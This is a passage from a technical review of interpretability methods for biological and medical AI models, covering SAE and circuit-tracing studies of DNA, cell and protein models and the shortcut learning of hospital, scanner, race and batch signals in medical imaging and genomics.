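Even a careful edit can mislead researchers if it changes the output by a route that the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024). Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but does not affect the output. The second controls the output but is 0 for every ordinary input. A researcher takes the embedding (1, 0) and replaces the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the corresponding part of (−1, 0), which gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model relies on the diagonal direction.

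Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. If two features carry the same evidence, removing either one alone may not change the prediction, as with the two interchangeable binding sites in the section on attribution maps. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a targeted edit that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a feature's role. For stronger evidence, they look for studies that control for reconstruction error and test alternative routes through the network.

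### The tree of life in Evo 2

The best-known structure found inside a DNA model is a map of bacterial evolution. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), researchers at Goodfire and Stanford took random stretches of 4,000 letters from the genomes of over 2,400 species. They ran each stretch through Evo 2 and averaged the embeddings from layer 24 to get one list of numbers per species. They chose the stretches independently for each species, so that two species would not look alike just because the model had read the same gene in both.

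They took the true distances from a published evolutionary tree based on 120 genes. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them. They then trained a linear map from the embeddings to ten numbers, so that the angle between two species in this smaller space would match their distance on the tree.

The correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.98 for the species used in training. It fell to about 0.9 when the researchers held out whole branches of the tree, about a fifth of the species at a time. The second figure is the fairer one because the map was not fitted to those branches. The ten dimensions account for most of the variation between the species' embeddings, about 70%.

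It is less clear what the ten dimensions represent. Goodfire's staff also counted how often each combination of up to four letters occurs in each genome. There are only 340 such combinations, yet a standard machine-learning program could predict a species' position in the ten-dimensional space from these counts with a correlation of about 0.9. (This is a different measurement from the 0.9 for held-out branches, which concerns distances between species.)

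In an online discussion of the result, a critic argued that it could arise without the model representing evolution. Any reasonable network gives similar embeddings to similar DNA, and closely related species have similar DNA, so evolutionary distance can be read from the embeddings whether or not the model uses it. Random sampling does not solve this, because relatives resemble each other across the whole genome in their share of G and C and in their preferred codons. The critic was also not surprised that ten dimensions are enough, since even a random projection to fewer dimensions can preserve distances fairly well. A defender replied that such a compact structure is some evidence that the model uses it. The critic agreed but considered the evidence weak, because the same structure would probably appear even if the model didn't use it.

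Goodfire's explanation is closer to the critic's than the title suggests. Goodfire compares the letter patterns to an author's writing style. If Evo 2 can recognise a species' style from the first part of a sequence, it can better predict the rest. Goodfire adds that evolution produced these patterns, for example through the way a cell repairs its DNA, and that they are not statistical accidents.

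The critic is right that the correlations do not show that Evo 2 uses the ten dimensions in its predictions. But the letter counts do not rule this out, because tracking preferred codons would help a model predict DNA. Most likely, Evo 2 uses genomic style, and the evolutionary tree can be recovered from that style because it is similar in related species.

Researchers could train the same ten-dimensional map on the letter counts alone. If it also reached 0.9 on held-out branches, Evo 2's embeddings would add little. Researchers could also shift a sequence's embedding from the position of one species to that of another and see whether the predictions move towards the second species' preferred codons. An equally large shift in a random direction would be the control. Goodfire leaves the question of how the model uses these representations to later work.

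### An atlas of two cell models

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a separate SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, the two models of gene activity in single cells, and ran ablations.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers in each embedding | 1,152 | 512 |
| Dictionary size per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
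| Features that were never active | 419 | 49 |
| Features in the atlas | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a known biological label | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Kendiukhov labeled features by checking whether the 20 genes on which each was most active shared a function in any of five databases. One feature, for example, was most active on genes for cell division.

He concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. This is an overstatement, because the total depends almost entirely on the dictionary size he chose. He made each of the 18 dictionaries four times as large as the embedding, which gave 4,608 features per dictionary and 82,944 in total. Removing the 419 that were never active leaves 82,525. If he had made the dictionaries twice as large, he would probably have counted nearly twice as many concepts.

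The total also counts the same biology repeatedly. Only 2–3% of features have a close match in the next layer, and no feature from the first layer is still recognisable after layer 11. Yet information about cell division, for example, presumably persists from layer to layer. Kendiukhov describes the model as rebuilding its biological content at every layer, so one concept may have a different entry in each of the 18 dictionaries. When he grouped features that tend to be active together, he found only 6 to 12 groups per layer. Those groups are broad (one covers all of metabolism), so the number of distinct concepts is probably well above 12 and far below 82,525.

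For the ablation test, he chose 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer and switched them off one at a time. He compared the change in the model's output for genes that matched the feature's label with the change for all other genes. The median change for matching genes was 2.36 times as large. It was more than twice as large for 30 of the 50 features, and 114.5 times as large for the most specific one.

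These features therefore affect Geneformer's predictions. The ratio is weaker evidence that they do what their labels suggest, because a feature gets its label from the genes on which it is most active. Switching the feature off directly changes only the embeddings where it is active, so the effect should fall mostly on those genes whatever the feature represents. An equally large random change to the same genes' embeddings would be a better comparison.

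The test failed on scGPT, where the median ratio was 0.98 and no feature reached 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to a flaw in the experiment, which gave every gene the value 1 because he had not saved the cells' real gene activity. The evidence that features have specific effects therefore comes from one layer of one model.

### Genes that work together and genes that control each other

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer's features reflect which genes control which others. A model can predict gene activity well without this information. For example, if two genes are both active in dividing cells, the activity of one helps predict the activity of the other, even if neither controls the other. But to predict what a drug against one gene will do, a biologist needs to know which other genes that gene controls.

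The test used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov took 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors whose targets are partly known. He ran the altered cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity had changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

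The SAEs had been trained only on leukaemia cells, which might have limited what they could represent, so he trained new ones on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The best of the four layers he tested gave 5 matches out of 48. None of the original three factors was among the five, which suggests that many of the matches in both tests were due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others, and that the limitation lies in the model, not in the SAEs. The first part is plausible, since an earlier study of the two models' attention weights, which he calls a companion, reached the same conclusion. The second part is less certain. With 20 altered cells per gene, an average of only 2.5 features responded to each gene, and he acknowledges that the database of known targets is incomplete.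 The SAE for layer 11 also misses about 18% of the variation in the embeddings, which could contain information about control.

### An algorithm extracted from scGPT

A useful structure inside a model might also work as a separate program. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea on blood development, in which stem cells mature into red cells, T cells and other types. AI agents first tested dozens of candidate structures in an automated search and rejected most of them. Kendiukhov then built a program in three stages from the one that passed.

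The first stage takes tables of 1,200 × 1,200 numbers from scGPT's attention heads, the units that combine information from different genes. It averages the tables separately over the early, middle and late layers, multiplies a cell's gene values by each average, and records the differences. This gives 2,400 numbers per cell and requires no training.

The second stage is a small trained adaptor that reduces these to ten numbers, z. It works much like Goodfire's map of the tree of life. The predicted distance between two cells i and j is

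β × arccos(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)),

which is the angle between their two lists times a constant β. Training adjusts the adaptor until these distances match the known number of developmental steps between cell types. The third stage is a simple classifier for each task.

Kendiukhov compared the result with standard tools on cells that were not used to train the adaptor. The first column of figures shows how well each method ordered cells by maturity (rank correlation, ignoring direction). The second is the AUROC for telling CD4 T cells from CD8 T cells. The third is balanced accuracy in naming a cell's stage of development.

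| Method | Order of maturity | CD4 or CD8 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted program | 0.439 | 0.867 | 0.552 |
| Palantir, a tool for tracing development | 0.331 | 0.750 | 0.423 |
| scVI, a smaller neural network | 0.274 | 0.849 | 0.512 |
| PCA, a standard way to summarise data | 0.259 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Raw values of 1,200 genes | 0.266 | 0.805 | 0.567 |

The program's clearest advantage is in ordering cells by maturity, but the comparison is tilted in its favour because its adaptor trained on known developmental distances, and the reference order comes from the same kind of developmental chart. Palantir and PCA receive no such information. The fairest test would train the same adaptor on raw gene values, or on random tables in place of scGPT's. Kendiukhov does report a small network trained directly on gene values. It was better than the extracted program at naming stages (0.504 against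 0.468 in that comparison) and worse at separating the T cells (0.827 against 0.856). scGPT's tables therefore seem to add something, but less than the results table above suggests.

He also reports that the program needs about 1,000 times fewer trained parameters than a network that uses scGPT's embeddings. That figure counts only the final classifiers, which have at most 170 parameters each, and leaves out the adaptor, which has at least 24,000. The 88 test rounds drew on only 15 donors, so they are far from independent. The method failed his own criteria on a small set of lung cells.

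The program is small enough to test one component at a time. A version built from a single attention head did about as well on classification, and a further compressed version has 64 components. Removing each in turn showed that four of them accounted for 66% of the total loss in performance, and the genes in these four point to recognisable groups of blood cells. But with only those four, accuracy in assigning cells to the main branches of blood development fell from 0.820 to 0.572.

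This ablation explains only the extracted program. Nobody removed the blood-development structure from scGPT itself to see whether the model's predictions of gene activity got worse. The structure may be useful to biologists even if scGPT hardly uses it.

### Untrained networks, random seeds and plain probes

Language model researchers have developed general tests of whether SAE features reflect anything a model learned. Versions of these tests for biological models appear to be rare.

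One test is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. If its features look as good as those from the trained network, their quality is weak evidence of learning. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which common scores were similar for trained and untrained language models in several settings. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, trained models did clearly better on most measures. But even in those tests, ordinary probes reached 84% accuracy on an untrained model, compared with 94% on a trained one. An untrained network still passes on much of its input, which a probe can use.

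Wesp and colleagues included this control in their radiology study. An untrained copy of Evo 2 would be just as valuable a control for the tree of life finding. If researchers could read evolutionary distance from the untrained copy's embeddings almost as well as from the trained model's, the critic would be largely right.

A related test leaves parts of the SAE itself random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), fully trained SAEs rebuilt the embeddings of language models significantly better than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at finding known concepts in only 21 of 30 comparisons, and at changing the model's behaviour in 20 of 30. The results suggest that training improves reconstruction more reliably than it makes the features useful, although with three training runs per version, the test could easily miss small differences.

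The random weights an SAE starts from also affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores, were less stable than an older type. Kendiukhov used TopK SAEs, and Evo 2's SAE uses the closely related BatchTopK.

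If biological SAEs are as unstable, a second run on Geneformer would produce another list of about 82,000 features, many of them different. The instability might also explain why the three transcription factors that matched in the first test all failed in the second, and why so few features match between layers. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of features as one useful way to divide up the embeddings, not as the list of what the model uses. An individual feature can still have a real effect, but a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

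The dictionary's size and the number of active features also matter. In a larger dictionary, one concept may split into several features. A specialised feature can also take over part of a general one. For example, an "exon" feature may be inactive on a gene's first exon because a "first exon" feature is active there instead. In an experiment reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Kendiukhov used a single setting, 32 active features and a fourfold dictionary, and lists this as a limitation.

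The last comparison is with methods that need no SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in work on language models, the advantage of SAE-based classifiers shrank once researchers compared them with better probes on the original embeddings. In a test of whether a model could be made to answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the embeddings scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods edited different layers. Wesp and colleagues' radiology results show a similar pattern.

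### Tracing a circuit through a protein model

An SAE describes an embedding at one point in the network, but it does not show how earlier layers produced that embedding or how later layers use it. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features in different layers that together produce a particular prediction.

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, accepted by ICML in 2026, presents ProtoMech, a method for finding circuits in protein models. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers.

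Each layer of ESM-2 has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the protein, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the embedding at each position. ProtoMech replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output instead of rebuilding its input. In ProtoMech, each prediction can draw on features from all the layers so far. For the third layer it is

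ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃ + b₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the active features in the first three layers, each W is a table of learned weights and b₃ is a list of offsets.

Tsui and colleagues ran ESM-2 with these replacements and measured how much of its performance remained on two tasks, recognising protein families (scored by F1) and predicting how mutations affect a protein's function (scored by rank correlation).

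| | Protein families | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ProtoMech, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| ProtoMech, selected circuit | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The circuits contain about 150 to 170 features on average, less than 1% of the total. The main finding is that such small circuits work at all. They keep 79% and 74% of the original performance, but these figures depend partly on the search, which added features until the circuit reached 70% or could improve no further.

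In the circuit for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, a feature in the first layer responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds into a feature in the third layer that responds to HRD, a three-letter pattern in the enzyme's active site. Features in the fifth layer respond to the places where the enzyme binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. The circuit explains a prediction in more detail than a list of features from one layer can.

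However, this account leaves out attention. Tsui and colleagues gave the replacement model the original attention outputs because performance dropped substantially when it had to compute them itself. The circuits therefore do not explain how ESM-2 combines information from distant parts of a protein. This matters because amino acids far apart in the chain can touch once the protein folds.

A replacement that gives the right outputs may also compute them differently from the original model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a transcoder can rely on shortcuts or memorised patterns instead of recovering the original circuit. ProtoMech may be an example, since its circuits did slightly better than ESM-2 itself (0.43 against 0.39) on protein families that ESM-2 recognised poorly. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the circuits filter out noise. That would be useful,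 but it would also mean that the circuits don't exactly reproduce what ESM-2 computes.

They also tried to design better proteins with the circuits by raising the activity of selected features. The designs beat those from separate transcoders in 71% of comparisons, but another neural network scored the designs, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

AMIR Lab's blog post *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* describes ProtoMech as a way to learn about biology itself. The comparison with a microscope is generous, because ProtoMech shows the inside of a model of proteins, and the researchers named its features using existing biological knowledge. In one example, they replaced a tryptophan in a bacterial protein, and two features for tryptophan stopped activating. That confirms the features' names, but any tryptophan detector would have responded the same way. A third feature, for contacts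 between water-repelling amino acids, also weakened. This result is more informative, and it fits the known role of that tryptophan in holding the protein together.

Scale is another obstacle. ProtoMech needed 28 million parameters to describe a model with 8 million, and the number of weight tables grows with the square of the number of layers. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates new proteins.

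*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Antimicrobial Resistance Proteins* (Chon, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, reports a first outside test on the same small ESM-2. Chon applied ProtoMech and the InterPLM SAE to beta-lactamases, enzymes that let bacteria survive antibiotics. Both methods found features that distinguish one class of these enzymes from the others. But several of the strongest candidates failed at some stage of his checks, and in ProtoMech the representation of the class seemed to be spread across features in layers 4 and 6. A biologist who looked only at the best-matching feature would have overestimated its role.

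## Has the model learned biology or an artefact of the data?

An ablation can show that a model uses a feature, but not that the feature has anything to do with disease. Kim and colleagues' tumour classifier relied on tissue folds because the researchers had arranged for folds to appear with normal samples. Ordinary datasets contain similar but unplanned patterns, which in medical imaging often come from differences between the hospitals that supplied the images.

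### How a model learns the scanner

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector (all numbers are invented). Hospital A treats the sickest patients, and 800 of its X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 100 of hospital B's. The hospitals use different scanners, and hospital A's scanner leaves the corners of each image slightly darker.

A network could predict pneumonia whenever the corners are dark, without using the lungs at all. It would be right for 800 patients at A and 900 at B, giving an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85. Dark corners are easier to detect than a faint shadow in a lung, so the network may well learn them first. Testing it on new patients from A and B would not reveal the shortcut, because the same rule works for them.

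At a third hospital, where 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the result depends on the scanner.

| Scanner at the third hospital | Model's answer | Accuracy | Pneumonia cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | Everyone has pneumonia | 10% | 100 of 100 |
| Same as B's | Nobody has pneumonia | 90% | 0 of 100 |

The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The second case is more dangerous, since an accuracy of 90% looks like success.

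Developers could catch this shortcut without a third hospital by calculating the AUROC at A and B separately. It would be 0.5 at each, because every patient at a hospital gets the same score. Real networks usually combine a shortcut with some signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to detect.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in real data. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

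A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Most of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, since ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. When each hospital was tested separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The 0.931 therefore overstated the network's skill at detecting pneumonia, which was about as good in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

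To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
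| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network performed better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to perform worse on data from other hospitals. The estimates in the last column are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on the corners of the image and on the metal markers that technicians use to label left and right. Covering the markers would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

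The heatmaps helped show where the hospital's signature was, but the outcome tests had already exposed the problem. A model built for a single hospital can have the same weakness. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). One reason the network could tell them apart was that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers discovered only by looking through the images.

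### COVID-19 and shortcuts that pass an outside test

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. With such data, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated these detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-positive images from publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Models trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

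Simpler networks did no better. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that the choice of network had a limited effect, while changing the data had a very large one.

The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the markers and borders.

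These results were only suggestive, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. This test used a single pair of X-rays, but it leaves little doubt that the model used the markers.

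The test on images from elsewhere had already shown a problem, and the explanations gave reason to doubt the performance that remained. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on position could keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold.

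DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that models should be explained before clinical use. The first conclusion is less certain than the evidence on markers. For example, networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, but this shows only that the detectors could have used that information.

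Even so, this is one of the best arguments for explaining how a model works as well as testing its outcomes, because a test at another hospital cannot expose a shortcut that works there too. Testers could compare sick and healthy patients X-rayed in the same position, but first someone has to suspect that position matters.

Researchers can find some shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. When the networks find no shortcuts in a dataset, this rules out only the kinds they were built to detect. DeGrave and Janizek recommend a simpler precaution,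 which is for every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative images.

### Race in medical images

Some unwanted signals are present at every hospital. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists had generally thought almost impossible. Race here is a social category, not a measure of genetic ancestry. The table shows how well the models identified Black patients.

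| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the training dataset | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Disease labels only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |

No obvious difference between the groups of patients explained the result. However, when the researchers trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, the AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the labels alone suggest, although balancing the groups may also have left fewer images for training.

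Saliency maps did not show where in the image the signal for race was. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the model could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole image.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings technicians use to take the images contribute to the signal models use to predict race. It also reports that correcting for these settings reduces underdiagnosis bias, a model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. Gichoya and colleagues had found that race prediction still worked on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital. The two findings are compatible, because staff can use the same machine differently for different patients.

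The signal may also depend on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex carried over to another institution, but predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly. The researchers concluded that the models had predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

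A network's ability to predict race does not show that a diagnostic model uses race, but there is some indirect evidence that this ability matters. According to an MIT announcement republished by Everyday AI, the models that best predicted demographic characteristics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This is a correlation, and the researchers say only that the models "may" be using demographic shortcuts.

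Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed the race signal, because it was there too. Saliency maps added little. Researchers learned more by training a network to predict race directly and by removing parts of the image to see whether the rest was still enough to predict it. To find out whether patients are harmed, a hospital needs to compare missed diagnoses between groups, which it can do without explaining the model. Gichoya and colleagues recommend audits of this kind by race, sex and age.

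### The hospital's signature in pathology encoders

Foundation models train on more varied data but have not solved the problem. Some differences between laboratories' slides are easy to see. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched tissue from two centres, with one centre's images markedly more purple.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested how strongly ten pathology encoders represent such differences. They used 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. de Jong had previously worked at Kaiko and later joined Aignostics, two pathology AI companies, while his co-authors worked at the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

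For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

adding up both counts over all 2,000 patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, this "robustness index" is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence on the embeddings than the centre does. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the centre and the cancer type from the embeddings. These are the results for four of the encoders.

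| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy in predicting the centre | Accuracy in predicting the cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |

Only Virchow2, the encoder in Kim and colleagues' study, had an index above 1, at 1.2.

To see whether this affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre did not matter, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. For example, a breast cancer patch might have been classified as colon cancer because it resembled colon patches from the same centre.

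The study shows how a model could harm patients, although it does not measure that harm, because pathologists do not need a model to tell breast from colon. If one centre treats mostly aggressive tumours, a model could learn to associate that centre's stain with a poor prognosis and then give misleading predictions for patients elsewhere whose slides have a similar colour.

A larger study by Kömen and colleagues covered 20 encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that none of them was fully robust, although encoders trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance. Other researchers are trying to change the encoders themselves, as in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

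In this case, simple probes revealed a risk before anyone had built a diagnostic product, but only a test at a new hospital can measure how much accuracy a product would lose there.

### Trying to remove the signature with sparse features

If an SAE isolates the scanner's signature in a few features, developers could switch those off and keep the biology. *EXPOSE* tested this at a hospital in Hamburg on 8,141 prostate cancer tissue samples, each scanned on two machines. Since both images in a pair show the same tissue, the differences between them come from the scanning, not the patient.

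They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on embeddings from the encoder H0-mini, and then a simple classifier to tell the scanners apart. They masked (set to zero) the features that pointed most strongly to the second scanner. Finally, they trained a new classifier, on images from the first scanner only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows this classifier's AUROC.

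| Test images | Original embedding | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two familiar scanners (average) | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Much longer staining | 0.617 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| The four unfamiliar conditions (average) | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

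The average under unfamiliar conditions rose by less than 0.01, and the model became worse on thin slices. Even this small gain required masking 91% of the features, so the removal was hardly targeted. Developers would not normally know in advance to mask so many. Validation on the familiar scanners would have led them to mask 256 features, which made the average under unfamiliar conditions slightly worse than with the original embedding.

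The gain may also have little to do with scanners, because a classifier can generalise better simply because it has fewer inputs. Masking 3,500 random features would test this, but *EXPOSE* reports random masking only for the structure of the embeddings, not for predicting relapse. H0-mini may also have left little room for improvement, since *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that it was already more robust than larger encoders.

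None of the images came from another hospital, so *EXPOSE* does not show that the method improves performance at unseen centres.

*GeoSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to a brain-scan model and deals with a different unwanted signal, the patient's age. Brains shrink and Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age, so a feature that only measures age could seem to predict the disease. The paper uses about 14,500 scans from the ADNI and AIBL studies and reports that 16 features predicted who would develop Alzheimer's better than the full embedding, and that these features replicated across separate groups of participants.

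That is more encouraging than the *EXPOSE* result, but it does not show that removing a scanner's signature helps at a new hospital. Researchers also tend to plan their scans more carefully than ordinary hospitals do, so agreement between two research studies is a fairly easy test.

### Why deleting a feature may not remove the signal

Information that identifies a hospital is rarely confined to one place. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, most regions were each enough to identify the hospital, and a network can represent the same information in many features.

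Suppose three features are each 1 for images from hospital A and 0 for images from hospital B. A classifier multiplies them by weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and adds the results, so an image from A gets 1 extra point. Deleting the first feature reduces this to 0.4. But retraining the classifier can then raise the second weight from 0.3 to 0.9, which restores the full point.

Ranking features by their weights can miss such copies, because a classifier trained to tell the hospitals apart may give all its weight to one of three identical features and none to the other two. After deleting features, researchers should train a new classifier to recognise the hospital from those that remain. If it still succeeds, a diagnostic model could also use the remaining features to recognise the hospital.

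Kim and colleagues' repair of the tissue-fold shortcut worked better, probably because a fold is a distinct object that a few features can represent and because they did not retrain the classifier afterwards.

Removing every trace of the hospital can also remove the signs of disease. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so erasing every difference between the sources would also erase the signs of COVID-19. No analysis of the model can separate two signals that always occur together in the data, so researchers need different data, such as *EXPOSE*'s paired scans or both positive and negative images from every hospital.

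### Batch, ancestry and related sequences in genomics

In genomics, the closest counterpart to a scanner's signature is a batch effect from the way laboratories process samples. In 2010, researchers at Boston University reported that 150 genetic variants could predict with 77% accuracy whether a person would live to extreme old age. They retracted the paper a year later. They had read some of the long-lived participants' DNA with a type of chip they had hardly used for the comparison group, and the chip made errors at certain positions.

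Interpretability helped in that case because the model was a readable list of variants. Other geneticists recognised that the chip tended to misread some of the strongest ones. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same errors without providing a list to check. The risk is greatest for models trained to separate patients from healthy people, such as the Pleiades classifiers for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Evo 2's likelihood score is less exposed to this risk because the model's training involved no patients.

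Ancestry can mislead a model in much the same way as the two hospitals. Suppose that 60% of people in one population and 20% in another carry a harmless variant. If the first population supplies 80% of the patients in a study but only 20% of the healthy participants, 52% of patients will carry the variant, compared with 28% of healthy participants. The variant is nearly twice as common among the patients, even though patients and healthy participants from the same population are equally likely to carry it.

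Many thousands of variants differ in frequency between populations, so a model could still infer ancestry from the rest if a hundred of them were deleted. Geneticists usually measure ancestry from the whole genome and adjust for it. They can also test a model separately within each population, as developers can test an imaging model within each hospital.

A third problem arises when the test set contains close relatives of the training sequences. Genes often belong to families descended from a common ancestor. In an invented example, 600 of a model's 1,000 test sequences have a close relative in the training data. The model is right for 95% of those and for 70% of the other 400, so its reported accuracy is 85%. For a sequence unlike any in the training data, 70% is the better estimate.

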